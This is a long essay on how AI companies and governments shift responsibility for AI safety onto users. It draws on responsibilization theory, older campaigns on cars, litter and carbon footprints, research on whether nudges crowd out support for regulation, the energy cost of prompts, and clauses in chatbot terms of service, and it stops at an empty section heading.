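# How responsibility for AI safety is shifted onto users, and what that leaves out

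## What responsibilization means

Responsibilization is a term from sociology for making individuals responsible for managing a risk that an institution created, controls or used to manage. Criminologists brought the word into use in the 1990s to describe how governments asked citizens to help prevent crime. Writers on technology now apply the idea to artificial intelligence (AI), because AI companies and governments often ask users to keep AI systems safe by checking answers, reading terms, changing settings or supervising children.

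A familiar example is the small-print notice that OpenAI attaches to its chatbot, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", quoted in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025). The advice is sound, but a user who follows it must decide which information is important, find a second source, compare the two and judge which one is right. OpenAI also has work to do on this problem, since it chose how to train the model, how confident the answers sound and when the product was good enough to release, but the notice mentions only what the user should do.

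### Where the idea comes from

The theory began in work on preventing crimes such as burglary and car theft. O'Malley (1992), in *Risk, power and crime prevention*, examined situational crime prevention, which makes crimes harder to commit (through better locks and lighting, for example) instead of reforming the people who commit them. He argued that the place and form of risk-based methods like this depend largely on the political programmes to which governments attach them. Some theorists had instead thought that such methods spread because they work more efficiently than older ones. O'Malley called the version that suited the market-minded governments of the time "prudentialism". Under it, prudent citizens lock up, insure and look out for themselves, whereas welfare states had spread such risks across everyone. On this account, governments leave risks with individuals by choice, not because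 a technique forces them to.

In *The Limits of the Sovereign State*, David Garland (1996), then at the University of Edinburgh, described how a government assigns responsibility in practice. He wrote that by the mid-1980s high crime had become a normal fact of British life, and official documents commonly conceded that the police and courts could not control it alone. Ministers could hardly announce that they were giving up, so the government started to act indirectly, by getting others to act. Garland called this a "responsibilization strategy". Researchers he quotes say the first step is to identify the people or organisations with the competence to reduce opportunities for crime, then ask whether they have a responsibility to do so and whether anyone can enforce it. The government then tried to persuade people through advertising campaigns, leaflets to households and support for Neighbourhood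 Watch groups, while insurers gave discounts in areas that had these groups. There were also tougher proposals, such as making shops bear the cost of prosecuting shoplifters.

People who apply Garland's term to AI tend to leave out his qualifications. He denied that the strategy was a simple off-loading of state functions. The British state kept all its traditional powers, its agencies grew, and where the strategy worked it made central government stronger, even as it weakened the idea of the state as the citizen's main protector. The duties also extended beyond private individuals. Garland's list of those the government wanted to enlist includes town planners, employers and manufacturers as well as parents and residents. In one of his examples, officials persuade car makers to build better security into their cars.

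Nikolas Rose, a British sociologist, was more interested in what such policies assume about people. Rose and Miller (1992) argued that authorities in liberal democracies rule less by constraining citizens than by "making up" citizens who can bear "a kind of regulated freedom". In *Government and Control* (2000), Rose described methods of governing that work "through, not in spite of, the autonomous choices" of those they govern. These methods oblige each person to be prudent, to calculate about the future and to buy security for the family from experts and profit-making firms. Rose called the result an "alloy of autonomization and responsibilization", meaning that the freedom and the duty arrive together, and nothing in his account implies that the duty makes the freedom fake. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave an example at a US Senate hearing in 2025, quoted by Maitra and colleagues,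 when he said that OpenAI wanted to give adults a lot of freedom in how they use AI and to "trust them to be responsible with the tool".

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck and his British colleague Anthony Giddens took a separate approach, seeing modern risk more as a product of late modernity as a whole than as something particular governments devised. In Beck's account, as class, family and lifelong employment lost influence, people had to shape their lives through their own decisions, and events that earlier generations had put down to fate began to look like personal failures. *Risk Society* (Beck, 1992) gives failed exams, unemployment and divorce as examples. Beck writes that how one lives becomes "the biographical solution of systemic contradictions", meaning that each person has to deal privately with a problem that arose between institutions. Giddens stressed that people who must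 keep choosing also depend on expert systems they cannot inspect.

Beck wrote scathingly that experts "dump their contradictions and conflicts at the feet of the individual" and add a well-meant invitation to judge it all critically. He remarked that, with pesticides everywhere, a basic course in chemistry was becoming a prerequisite for survival. The remark applies equally to a course in AI literacy. Beck also predicted that people would cope with demands on this scale by not listening, simplifying and becoming apathetic.

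The two traditions are not fully compatible. In *Governmentality and Risk*, O'Malley (2008) contrasts Beck, who treated risk as one unified thing, with the study of "governmentality", an approach that he and Rose took from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. This approach examines the many forms that risk takes as a technique of government and their very different consequences for the governed. For AI, the two traditions answer separate questions. Beck helps explain why someone misled by a chatbot may feel foolish and keep quiet. O'Malley and Garland direct attention to whoever decided that catching the error was that person's job.

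By 2008 the term had reached the sociology of business, in an argument that governments were adopting the methods of the market while companies were adopting the language of morality, such as "corporate social responsibility". According to this argument, the moral language supported government by market instead of restraining it. This extension of the term is useful because it shows that a company can both receive responsibility and pass it on. Governments may invite an AI company to behave responsibly without requiring it to, and the company may then impose duties on its customers by contract.

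### Four kinds of responsibility

"The user is responsible" can mean several things, and arguments about AI often go wrong by switching between them. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Porter, Ryan and colleagues build on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish causing an event, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable and being morally responsible. They accept that an AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but deny that it can have moral or legal duties, partly because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Those duties therefore fall to people and institutions.

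Four parties matter in most cases. The developer builds and trains an AI model. The deployer offers an AI system to others or uses it in its own work. The deployer is often also the developer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The user gives the system instructions or relies on its output. A third party suffers harm from a system they did not use.

The following invented case involves all four parties. A letting agency (the deployer) buys a chatbot from a software company (the developer) to summarise rental applicants' files. A clerk (the user) asks it to summarise one applicant's file. The chatbot wrongly states that a previous landlord evicted the applicant (the third party). The clerk passes this on, and the applicant does not get the flat.

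| Kind of responsibility | Meaning | In the letting agency |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking responsibility | A duty to prevent harm | The clerk should compare the summary with the file. The agency should leave time for that. The developer should measure how often its summaries contain inventions. |
| Blame | A judgement that someone did wrong | The clerk skipped the check, or a manager set a quota that ruled it out. |
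| Accountability | Having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences | The clerk answers to her manager and the agency to a regulator. The developer may answer to nobody. |
| Liability | A legal duty to pay for or repair harm | A court orders the agency to compensate the applicant. |

An actor can easily have one of these four kinds of responsibility without the others. The clerk had a duty to check, but if she had sixty files to clear in an hour, she deserves little blame. The agency may have to pay even if everyone in it behaved decently. The clerk, the agency and the developer all helped to cause the harm, and Porter and colleagues count an actor as causally responsible if it was one of the causes, even if it wasn't the most important. The clerk is the easiest to notice because she is the last human being in the sequence.

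The function of a warning notice changes after something goes wrong. When the clerk first reads "check important info", it is advice about what to do. After the applicant complains, the same words become an argument about blame, and perhaps liability, because the agency told the clerk to check and she didn't. The applicant never saw the notice and had nothing to check.

### A working definition

Garland and Rose used "responsibilization" broadly, but a narrower definition works better for judging what AI companies and governments do. It has three conditions. An institution gives individuals the duty to manage a risk that the institution created, controls or used to manage. It does not give them the means to do so, such as knowledge, time, tools or authority. And when harm follows, people discuss what the user did and overlook the institution's own choices, including what it built.

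A duty given to individuals is fair if they also receive the means to carry it out and the institution's own choices stay open to question. For example, a leaflet in a box of tablets might tell the patient not to drink alcohol during the treatment. This is fair because the instruction is specific, only she controls what she drinks, and the manufacturer still has to answer for the drug. By contrast, no reasonable regulator would allow a leaflet telling her that some of the tablets contain the wrong dose and that she should check the important ones. She has no laboratory to test them in and, worse, the leaflet would shift attention from the factory's mistakes to how careful she is.

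Where the chatbot notice falls between the two leaflets depends on who is reading it. The same words can impose a fair duty on one person and responsibilize another. A programmer can run the code a chatbot has written and see whether it works. A lawyer can look up a case in a legal database, has the training to understand it and charges for doing so. Someone who asks for a plain-language summary of a forty-page contract because she could not follow it is much closer to the patient without a laboratory.

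Porter and colleagues make the question of means more precise. They hold that a duty attached to a role should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the person's abilities and the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable duty is taking over a self-driving vehicle instantly. "Check important info" is not very clear, because a user often finds out which information was important only after it has turned out to be wrong. For the letting clerk, the duty to check is also barely achievable and conflicts with her quota.

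The most relevant work on how institutional choices get overlooked concerns public offices. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) use "ethics sinks" to mean arrangements in which responsibility is lost once an AI system, whose moral status people dispute, enters a bureaucracy. They argue that AI does not make these sinks inevitable and that any that appear result from how the structure was designed. Their argument is conceptual and about government agencies, so it applies to consumer chatbots only by analogy, but the analogy is a good one. For example, if a letting agency buys software, sets a quota and requires clerks to verify everything, a later inquiry can overlook the quota even if everyone at the agency is honest.

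### The argument applied to AI

In a November 2025 essay, Maitra and colleagues, three AI ethics researchers, argue that public debate has turned the individual's use of AI into a moral question, and that this deflects responsibility from companies and governments. They begin with fans who turned on Taylor Swift over the alleged use of AI in a music video, then discuss quite different cases.

Some examples concern the environment. Journalists and researchers report AI's energy use per query or per video, Altman has remarked that politeness to a chatbot wastes computing resources, and one proposal would put carbon labels on AI products so that users could choose efficient ones. Meanwhile, chatbots suggest follow-ups that encourage people to keep chatting. At work and in education, colleagues and teachers shame people for using AI at all, and the essay reports that nearly half of American workers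 hide their use to avoid judgement. On false information, the essay cites a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. That figure describes 2025 systems and will be out of date, but the complaint behind it still applies. A company that designs its product to sound confident and then adds a line about mistakes leaves the user to sort out the contradiction.

The essay's strongest examples are companion apps, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. Character.AI reminds its users that the AI is not a real person. Replika warns that its AI "is not equipped to give advice", and at the time of the essay the app had no effective way to verify users' ages. Maitra and colleagues grant that such warnings may be sensible in themselves, but they ask why teenagers can freely use apps so misleading that they need the warnings.

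Some of these cases are stronger than others. The companion apps and the notice about mistakes show all three marks, because a company is telling users to manage a fault or hazard in a product whose design only the company controls. Colleagues and commentators do most of the shaming of AI users, and they aren't passing on a risk they were responsible for managing, so the shaming is ordinary moral criticism, fair or unfair. Energy figures per query are statistics, and they create a duty only when somebody uses them to tell people to cut down. A carbon label even gives users some of the means to do so, by providing information they lacked. The essay would have been more persuasive if it had kept to products.

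Maitra and colleagues do not mean "to imply that users bear no responsibility at all". They write that lawyers have rightly faced penalties for citing AI-generated falsehoods in court, because lawyers have professional duties of their own. They also admire people who choose to restrain their use of AI, but object to a policy that depends on everyone doing so. They deny that misuse by some users entitles companies and governments to relax safety measures. On this view, one party's responsibility does not reduce another's, so developers still have a duty to make false citations rarer even though lawyers have a duty to check them.

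The essay's disagreement with defenders of user responsibility is therefore narrower than its tone suggests. It concerns what companies still owe after users have done their part. To address that, Maitra and colleagues want compensation for harm, product recalls or withdrawals, better design and new law. They also say that talk of individual morality crowds out political action. That is a claim about public opinion, and the evidence for it comes mostly from older campaigns, such as those on climate.

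The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff goes further in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025), arguing that ethics should give up its "fetishising of the individual moral agent". Many of AI's harms, he argues, appear only in the aggregate, when large numbers of people each do something that seems reasonable or even fun to them. Asking whether any one of them behaved well misses the harm, so in his view the most important ethical decisions are political ones about which companies may build what. Individuals still have the demanding task of learning to see structures of power and acting on them together, but they do this as citizens, and it does not involve checking a chatbot's answers.

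### Is every appeal to prudence suspect?

Sceptics complain that the concept can be applied to anything, and the history of the word supports their complaint. Garland applied it to householders and car manufacturers, and later writers applied it to corporations with ethics programmes, so the term no longer refers specifically to a shift of responsibility onto individuals. Rose's version has a further problem. If authorities govern people through their freedom, then both restrictions and liberties are forms of control, and it becomes hard to imagine a policy that would count against the theory.

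Some of these transfers also do good. UNESA's *Governing Through Responsibility*, a policy brief from the State University of Surabaya in Indonesia, says that asking citizens and communities to manage public risks can improve participation and local capacity, but can also shift costs, unpaid work and blame onto those with the fewest resources. The research also has a weakness of method, because researchers in the tradition of Rose and O'Malley mostly study programmes and the thinking behind them, which cannot show whether people took up the duty or whether it hurt them. Garland himself noted that the government was far more enthusiastic about Neighbourhood Watch than the scheme's success in preventing crime justified.

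The best reply is to adopt the narrower definition, under which many appeals to prudence are unobjectionable. It is fair to warn people about mixing alcohol and tablets, and to expect a lawyer to read the cases she cites. The steering lock is not a counterexample either, because the government took the problem to the party that could fix it for every driver at once. Whether the definition applies depends on facts that people can investigate: what users could do, what the company could have done and at what cost, and whether the company mentioned its own part when it told users about theirs.

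In the passage that Garland quotes, the crime-prevention planners asked who had the competence to reduce the risk before they asked who should feel responsible. When a chatbot gives false answers, the developer can measure errors across millions of conversations and reduce them for everyone, while a user can catch them one at a time, if she knows the subject. Users still have reason to check, but a government that took the planners' first question seriously would go to the developer first.

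Whether an institution's choices have "dropped out of view" is a matter of degree, and people will judge it differently. A developer that publishes a long report on its model's error rates and also prints the one-line notice has not, strictly speaking, hidden anything, but far more people will see the notice than open the report. Critics who accuse an institution of responsibilization should be able to name the choice that was obscured and say who made it.

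## Lessons from cars, litter and carbon footprints

Decades before chatbots carried warnings, carmakers, packaging companies and an oil company asked the public to manage dangers that came partly from the companies' own products. These campaigns help in judging AI because we can look back at what each industry wanted to avoid and what reduced the harm. Behavioural scientists have also run experiments on whether such messages weaken support for regulation, with mixed results.

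### Three older campaigns

American campaigns against road deaths long concentrated on the driver. Schools taught driver education, posters urged care, and carmakers helped pay for this work through the Automotive Safety Foundation, which the industry set up in 1937. The policy at stake was federal safety standards for the cars themselves. Congress authorized them in 1966, a year after the lawyer Ralph Nader attacked the industry's designs in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. New cars soon had to have seat belts, and steering columns that collapse in a crash instead of impaling the driver. The death rate fell from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to a little over 1 in the mid-2010s.

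Safer cars share the credit with roads, emergency medicine and drink-driving laws, which improved over the same decades. Drivers also mattered, because seat belts save only the people who wear them, and few Americans did until states began to require it in the 1980s. The old campaigns were right that drivers cause most crashes, but they left out that carmakers decide what the driver's chest hits in a crash and can design cars with crashes in mind.

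The litter campaign is better known. In 1971 American television began showing an advertisement in which an actor in Native American dress sheds a tear over a polluted landscape, with the slogan "People start pollution. People can stop it." In *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*, an extract from their 2026 book, Chater and Loewenstein point out that Keep America Beautiful, the group behind the advertisement, had sponsors such as the American Can Corporation and the Owens-Illinois Glass Company. The same companies were fighting "bottle bills", laws that give people a deposit back when they return a container.

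The clearest figures on what worked come from a later fight over plastic bags. Chater and Loewenstein (2023) report in *The i-frame and the s-frame* that San Jose, California, found 89% fewer bags in its storm drains and 60% fewer in rivers and residential areas after banning them. These are before-and-after figures for one city and one kind of litter, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. Persuasion can also work. In Copenhagen, painted footprints leading to bright bins cut littering by 46%, but Chater and Loewenstein found only one other place that had adopted the idea. Industry lobbying helped persuade ten American states to forbid their towns from banning bags, while only two states had banned them.

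In the carbon case, BP paid for much of the message. In the early 2000s it launched a large advertising campaign under the tagline "Beyond Petroleum" and offered the public a calculator to work out their personal "carbon footprint". Nearly 300,000 people completed it in 2004, and campaigners, media organisations and government agencies then built their own calculators. The rules at stake were carbon taxes and limits on fossil fuels. Chater and Loewenstein follow the climate scientist Michael Mann in reading the campaign as a deliberate attempt to make climate change look like a problem of personal conduct. The outcome is still undecided, but they credit system-wide measures with cleaning up electricity generation in many countries.

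A message can be true even if its sponsor benefits from it. People do drop litter, and households do burn fuel. But in all three cases, the advice covered only the part of the problem that the public controlled, and the sponsor had a financial interest in keeping the discussion on that part. AI companies that print warnings under their chatbots have a similar interest, which is a reason to look at what else they are doing about errors and which laws they oppose.

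### Changing the players or changing the game

Nick Chater, a psychologist, and George Loewenstein, an economist, built a general argument on cases like these. They distinguish individual-level ("i-frame") measures, which try to change what people do within the existing rules, from system-level ("s-frame") measures, which change the rules, the product or the incentives. A calorie label is an individual-level measure, while a sugar tax is a system-level one. Legal disclaimers and slogans such as "please drink responsibly" are also individual-level, as "check important info" would be. Some measures are harder to classify, such as an employer enrolling workers in a pension unless they object.

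Their article is partly a confession, because both men had spent much of their careers on individual-level measures. They describe a recurring pattern in which companies present a problem as one of personal responsibility, behavioural scientists offer ways to help people behave better, and governments welcome a cheap alternative to taxes and regulation. The results are disappointing, and meanwhile the companies lobby hard over the rules. Chater and Loewenstein blame the present rules rather than greedy executives. They think a company under those rules will almost inevitably act this way, so the remedy is to change the rules.

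Much of their case rests on the weakness of "nudges", which steer people by changing how choices are presented, without banning anything or changing prices much. *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges in academic journals with 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that test such measures for governments. Nudges raised the share of people doing the desired thing by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journals, but only 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. About 70% of the gap came from journals selectively publishing successful trials, a problem made worse by small samples, which produce more flukes.

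The increase of 1.4 points, an 8% improvement on what people did without the nudge, is still worth having if the nudge costs almost nothing. But it is far too small to replace a rule that prevents most of a harm.

For environmental behaviour the average may be smaller still. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies of measures that offered no financial incentive. On a conventional average, a person who received one of these measures had a 54% chance of behaving more greenly than the average person who did not, where 50% would mean no effect. After the researchers corrected for publication bias, their best estimate was zero. A different set of corrections could not tell a small effect from none, and the researchers also found signs that some measures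 work.

A more encouraging review, *Field interventions for climate change mitigation behaviors*, combined ten earlier reviews covering 430 studies and found an average benefit of 0.31 standard deviations, more than three times the conventional estimate that Hardaker and colleagues started from. But that figure is not corrected for publication bias, which is the issue in dispute.

Even a measure that changes behaviour may not change the outcome. When Swiss electricity suppliers put customers on a more expensive green tariff by default, over 85% of individuals and 75% of businesses stayed on it for years. Chater and Loewenstein argue that the switch mostly reassigned existing green electricity to different customers and did not directly change how the country generated power. Similarly, a campaign might get people to check more of the answers AI gives them without making those answers any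 more accurate.

The comparison between individual-level and system-level measures is not entirely fair because, as Chater and Loewenstein point out, the two are hard to test in the same way. Researchers can send different letters to thousands of taxpayers and compare the results, but they can rarely give half a country a different tax system. Individual-level measures therefore undergo strict tests that show how small their effects are, whereas the evidence for bans and taxes usually comes from comparing places or periods. Chater and Loewenstein also concede that many system-level measures fail or backfire.

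### Do small measures weaken support for larger ones?

Chater and Loewenstein's more serious charge is that individual-level measures draw support away from system-level ones, an effect known as crowding out. They offer several reasons to expect it. People tend to treat responsibility as a fixed quantity, so giving more to one party leaves less for another. They also tend to explain events by people's character and overlook their circumstances. And someone who has taken one step against a danger may worry less about it. American farmers who had adapted their methods to climate change, for instance, were less supportive of government climate policy, though this may be because farmers who distrust the government prefer to adapt on their own.

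For a long time the claim had little direct evidence. In 2017 Richard Thaler, the economist who did most to popularise nudges, complained that the only reference he had seen for it was an opinion article Loewenstein had co-written. According to *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, the complaint prompted David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein to test the claim in six experiments, published in 2019.

In the first, 201 people read about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a nudge that would put households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. Half of them could choose only whether to introduce the tax, and 70% supported it. The other half could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and 55% supported the tax.

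Later experiments varied the description of the tax and the order of the questions. In the last three rows of the table, everyone considered both policies, and the columns compare people who decided on the tax first with those who decided on the nudge first.

| Comparison | Tax alone or first | Nudge also available, or first | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 201 people | 70% | 55% | Yes |
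| Repeat with 401 people | 72% | 63% | No |
| Tax described as raising the cost of necessities, 399 people | 46% | 38% | No |
| Same description, about 400 new people | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| Order varied, 409 people | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| Order varied, 321 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Order varied again, 379 people | 70% | 60% | No |

All seven comparisons point the same way, although three of them, taken alone, could be due to chance. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein also checked whether people simply dislike choosing two policies at once. They offered the carbon tax alongside a nudge for retirement saving, and support for the tax stayed at 44%. So a nudge affected support for the tax only if it addressed the same problem. The policy-school graduates were no less susceptible than anyone else, even though more than half of them had held jobs in which they influenced public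 policy.

Participants in the first experiment rated the tax and the nudge as about equally effective, and the tax as much more painful, so it was sensible for them to prefer the nudge. But the nudge would achieve little, and explaining this removed the effect. In the final experiment, support for the tax was 72% among people who were given the explanation, compared with 60% among people who had the nudge first without it. Support for the nudge itself hardly changed. If this holds more widely, governments can offer small measures without losing support for large ones, as long as they are honest about how little the small ones will achieve.

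Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Costly Distractions*, found a related effect on blame. In two experiments with a total of 1,800 participants, some people read about policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, and others read about taxes and mandates. Those who read about individual policies were more likely to propose such policies and to hold individuals responsible for solving the problem. They were also more likely to donate to a group that educates individuals rather than one that seeks reform. This is more relevant to AI than the carbon tax results, because it concerns who people think should fix a problem.

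Some evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that focusing on personal behaviour can weaken support for collective action. In Japan, a researcher asked randomly chosen households to report what they did to save energy, and those households became less supportive of a carbon tax. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) describes a similar effect in agriculture, where thinking about low-cost measures lowered support for national climate policy. Stanford's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* (2025) reports that teaching people only about personal behaviour can make them less willing to vote or protest over the climate.

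Other researchers have looked for crowding out and not found it. In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 303 Iranians, 308 Australian students and just over 600 members of the Australian public. Participants rated the effectiveness of climate measures, and the researchers varied the mix of individual and systemic measures. In the Australian public sample, some people saw only individual measures, the condition most likely to reveal crowding out. The mix made no significant difference to support for government policy, how much responsibility people assigned to government, or any of the other main attitudes measured.

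That study does not directly contradict the earlier ones, because the task was different. Its participants rated a list of measures and then gave their views on policy, whereas participants in the 2019 study chose between a tax and a cheap alternative, and those in *Costly Distractions* wrote their own policy proposals. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that writing proposals may have led people to repeat what they had just read. One of their own results does fit the crowding-out theory. Members of the Australian public who said they encountered more individual-level measures in daily life were slightly less supportive of climate policy, though this is only a correlation.

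Institute for PR's *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior* summarises three American surveys from 2021 and 2022, two with more than 2,400 respondents each. People reminded of what they had already done for the climate felt more strongly that they had done enough. The theory predicts that they would then lose interest in collective action, but their willingness to take part did not fall. Their support for a carbon tax on companies rose, and their support for one on individuals stayed the same.

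The longest study also found little sign of crowding out. *Do personal climate actions crowd out collective action and policy support?*, which Ghasemi also led, followed almost 2,800 Australians between 2021 and 2024. People who did more in private, such as recycling or cycling to work, also tended to sign more petitions and support more climate policy. But when someone started doing more in private, their political engagement did not reliably rise or fall a year later. The researchers think private and political action both express values that people already hold, as Lyne (2026) explains in *Recycling isn't a distraction, but it won't stop climate change either*. Collective action and policy support did decline slightly over the period, and Ghasemi suggests the cost of living may be why.

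Some psychologists reject Chater and Loewenstein's framing altogether. Zhao and Chen (2023) reply in *i-Frame interventions enhance s-frame interventions* that individual measures can increase support for systemic reform, and that systemic reforms can fail without them. Seat belts illustrate the second point, because requiring manufacturers to fit them did little for drivers who left them unfastened. Chater and Loewenstein agree that the two kinds of measure can work together, and they cite smoking, where governments combined graphic warnings with taxes and bans. The two sides disagree about how often this happens when an industry pays for the individual measures.

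Crowding out therefore happens under some conditions but is far from a general law. The best-supported finding is that people become less willing to back a costly policy when they are offered a painless one for the same problem and overestimate what it can do. There is much weaker evidence that doing one's own part makes a person politically complacent, and the four-year study counts against that idea. All of this research measures what the public thinks or does, so it cannot show whether a company's campaign ever stopped a law. That may depend more on lobbying and on how ministers spend their limited time. Ghasemi similarly cautions that the Australian results are no reason to dismiss the concern that governments and companies use consumer advice to avoid their own responsibilities.

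### The energy cost of a prompt

The comparison with carbon footprints is closest for AI's energy use. Companies and journalists give figures per query, and people have told one another to stop saying "please" and "thank you" to chatbots. Altman's joke about the cost of politeness was in favour of it, however, as he called the money "well spent". Maitra and colleagues compare the wider shaming of AI users with the criticism of the climate activist Greta Thunberg for using plastic bottles.

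A user who gave up sending ten separate thank-you messages a day would save about 0.9 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which a two-kilowatt heater uses in under half an hour. This assumes that each message uses 0.24 watt-hours, the figure Google gave in August 2025 for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps, not counting the energy spent on training the model. If a billion people did the same, they would save about 0.9 terawatt-hours a year. That is roughly 0.2% of the 415 or so terawatt-hours that the International Energy Agency estimated the world's data centres, including those that do no AI work, used in 2024.

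Google also reported that it had cut the energy used by the median prompt by a factor of 33 in a year. A user would have had to give up 97% of her prompts to save as much. A data centre's location also matters, because a grid that runs mostly on coal emits more than ten times as much carbon per unit of electricity as one that runs mostly on hydroelectric or nuclear power. Users don't control the model's efficiency or the source of its electricity, and chatbots don't normally show how much energy an answer used.

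Efficiency alone won't solve the problem, since using less energy per prompt can lead to more prompts. In 2025 the agency expected data centres' electricity consumption to more than double by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours. Companies' building plans, electricity suppliers and the officials who approve new sites mainly determine how much of that growth happens and what kind of power it uses.

Some users do have choices that matter. The median text prompt is a poor guide to the energy used by video generation, or by an AI agent that works on a task for hours. A business that runs thousands of such tasks could save a lot of energy by choosing a smaller model, and could ask suppliers for energy figures before signing a contract. It is reasonable to expect this of a large customer, but there is much less reason to ask individuals to be curt with a chatbot, because that would save a trivial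 amount of energy even if everyone did it.

None of the crowding-out experiments described here covered AI policy, so applying them to AI is an argument by analogy. An AI literacy programme that a government offers in place of regulation looks a lot like the green electricity nudge, because it is painless, addresses the same problem as regulation would and may sound more effective than it is. A notice telling users to check answers is closer to advice about recycling, where the evidence of crowding out is weaker.

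A simple survey experiment could test this directly. Researchers could ask one group whether they support a law that makes developers meet an accuracy standard, and offer a second group the same law alongside a literacy programme. A third group could see both options with an honest estimate of how many errors the programme would prevent. If support for the law fell in the second group and recovered in the third, the problem would be overselling the programme, and governments could run one without giving up on regulation.

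## What AI companies tell users they are responsible for

The litter and carbon campaigns could only ask people to change their behaviour, but AI companies can also write their requests into a contract that people must accept before using their products. A user may therefore find the same duty in a notice under the chat box, in the terms of use, in a list of forbidden uses and in general safety advice. These texts differ in what happens to a user who ignores them and in whether the company takes on a matching duty.

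### From a notice to a contract

OpenAI's notice about checking important information carries no penalty, but its *Terms of Use* (2026) make checking a binding obligation for individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK: "You must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case". These users also accept that they use outputs at their "sole risk". OpenAI writes that it is constantly working to make its services more accurate, but this is only a statement of intent. It supplies the services "as is" and guarantees no level of accuracy.

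Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which govern its chatbot, Claude, contain a similar clause: "You should not rely on any Outputs or Actions without independently confirming their accuracy". "Actions" are things that Claude does for the user, such as operating other software, and the user is responsible for all of them. Anthropic also warns that outputs may be badly wrong even when their level of detail makes them look right. The warning is honest and useful, but it implies that users can't judge an answer by reading it carefully. They need a second source, and many people ask a chatbot because they don't have one. Actions are even harder to check, since a user may discover a mistake only after Claude has made it.

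| Clause | OpenAI, from January 2026 | Anthropic, from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 13, with a parent's permission if under 18 | 18 |
| What the user is responsible for | Inputs and outputs | Inputs and Claude's actions |
| Guarantee of accuracy | None | None |
| Most the company agrees to pay | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is more |
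| Must individuals cover the company's losses if others make claims against it? | No, only businesses and organisations | Yes |

OpenAI agrees to pay at most $240 in damages to a subscriber who pays $20 a month, and Anthropic agrees to pay at most $120. For a free account, the limit is $100 at either company. Both companies say these limits apply only as far as the law allows, so a court may set them aside. OpenAI also requires users to settle disputes individually through arbitration, a private process without a jury, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. Users can still go to small claims court, but few people will pursue $100 alone, and OpenAI's terms don't allow them to join a class action.

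The age rules depend largely on parents. OpenAI asks anyone under 18 to get permission, but it doesn't promise in its age clause to check whether they did. OpenAI's *Business Terms* also place a duty on business customers, who must not let minors use the services without a parent's consent. AI companies can do some of this checking themselves. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* describes a policy for consumer accounts, in force since July 2026, that covers data from verification checks. If Anthropic uses such checks to enforce its age limit, it will take over part of a duty that its terms leave with the user.

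In its terms for the Copilot chatbot, apparently last updated in October 2025, Microsoft described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice, as Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* reports. The phrase goes back to Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, which covered an earlier product. After users noticed it in the spring of 2026, Microsoft said that Copilot was meant for all uses, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft denies Copilot is only for entertainment purpose* (2026). Microsoft also conceded that the wording needed updating. This may have been carelessness, but for months Microsoft sold Copilot as a tool for work while telling individual users in its terms that it was only for entertainment.

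Some of these duties are fair. OpenAI's *Service Terms* say that people using ChatGPT for Healthcare should always verify its information and exercise their own professional judgement about patients. A doctor has the training and the records to do that. But individual users also have to evaluate outputs, regardless of how much they know about the subject.

### Answering for what the model writes

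Other companies' contracts follow the same pattern. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the terms that consumers in the European Union accept for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, the French service Le Chat and the Chinese service DeepSeek. They archived 21 documents on 6 November 2025. Two people answered 59 questions about each service's terms, and a colleague with experience of legal terms settled the 86 cases where their answers differed or only one of them had found something.

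All six providers made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the provider's rules. They did not accept liability for outputs or promise that outputs would be accurate, and they could suspend or close the account of a user who broke the rules. Mistral, the company behind Le Chat, also barred customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required them to. It did not make clear whether this applied to individual consumers.

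Pandit and colleagues argue that users cannot carry out the duty they have accepted. An output depends on what the user typed, the model, and hidden instructions that the company adds to the user's request. If the output breaks a rule, the user can only rephrase the request and hope for a better result. Someone using a word processor can reasonably answer for every sentence because she wrote them all, but a chatbot's user has no say over the training data or the filters.

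The study covered only documents that formed part of the contract, so it would have missed guidance on a help page or in the app. It also did not compare AI terms with ordinary software terms, and the researchers acknowledge that other services probably use similar disclaimers of warranty. Three of the companies have since revised some of their documents, although a preliminary check suggested that several of the main problems remained. The clause on responsibility for outputs is the most important finding here because it concerns something the company's own product generates.

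### Lists of forbidden uses

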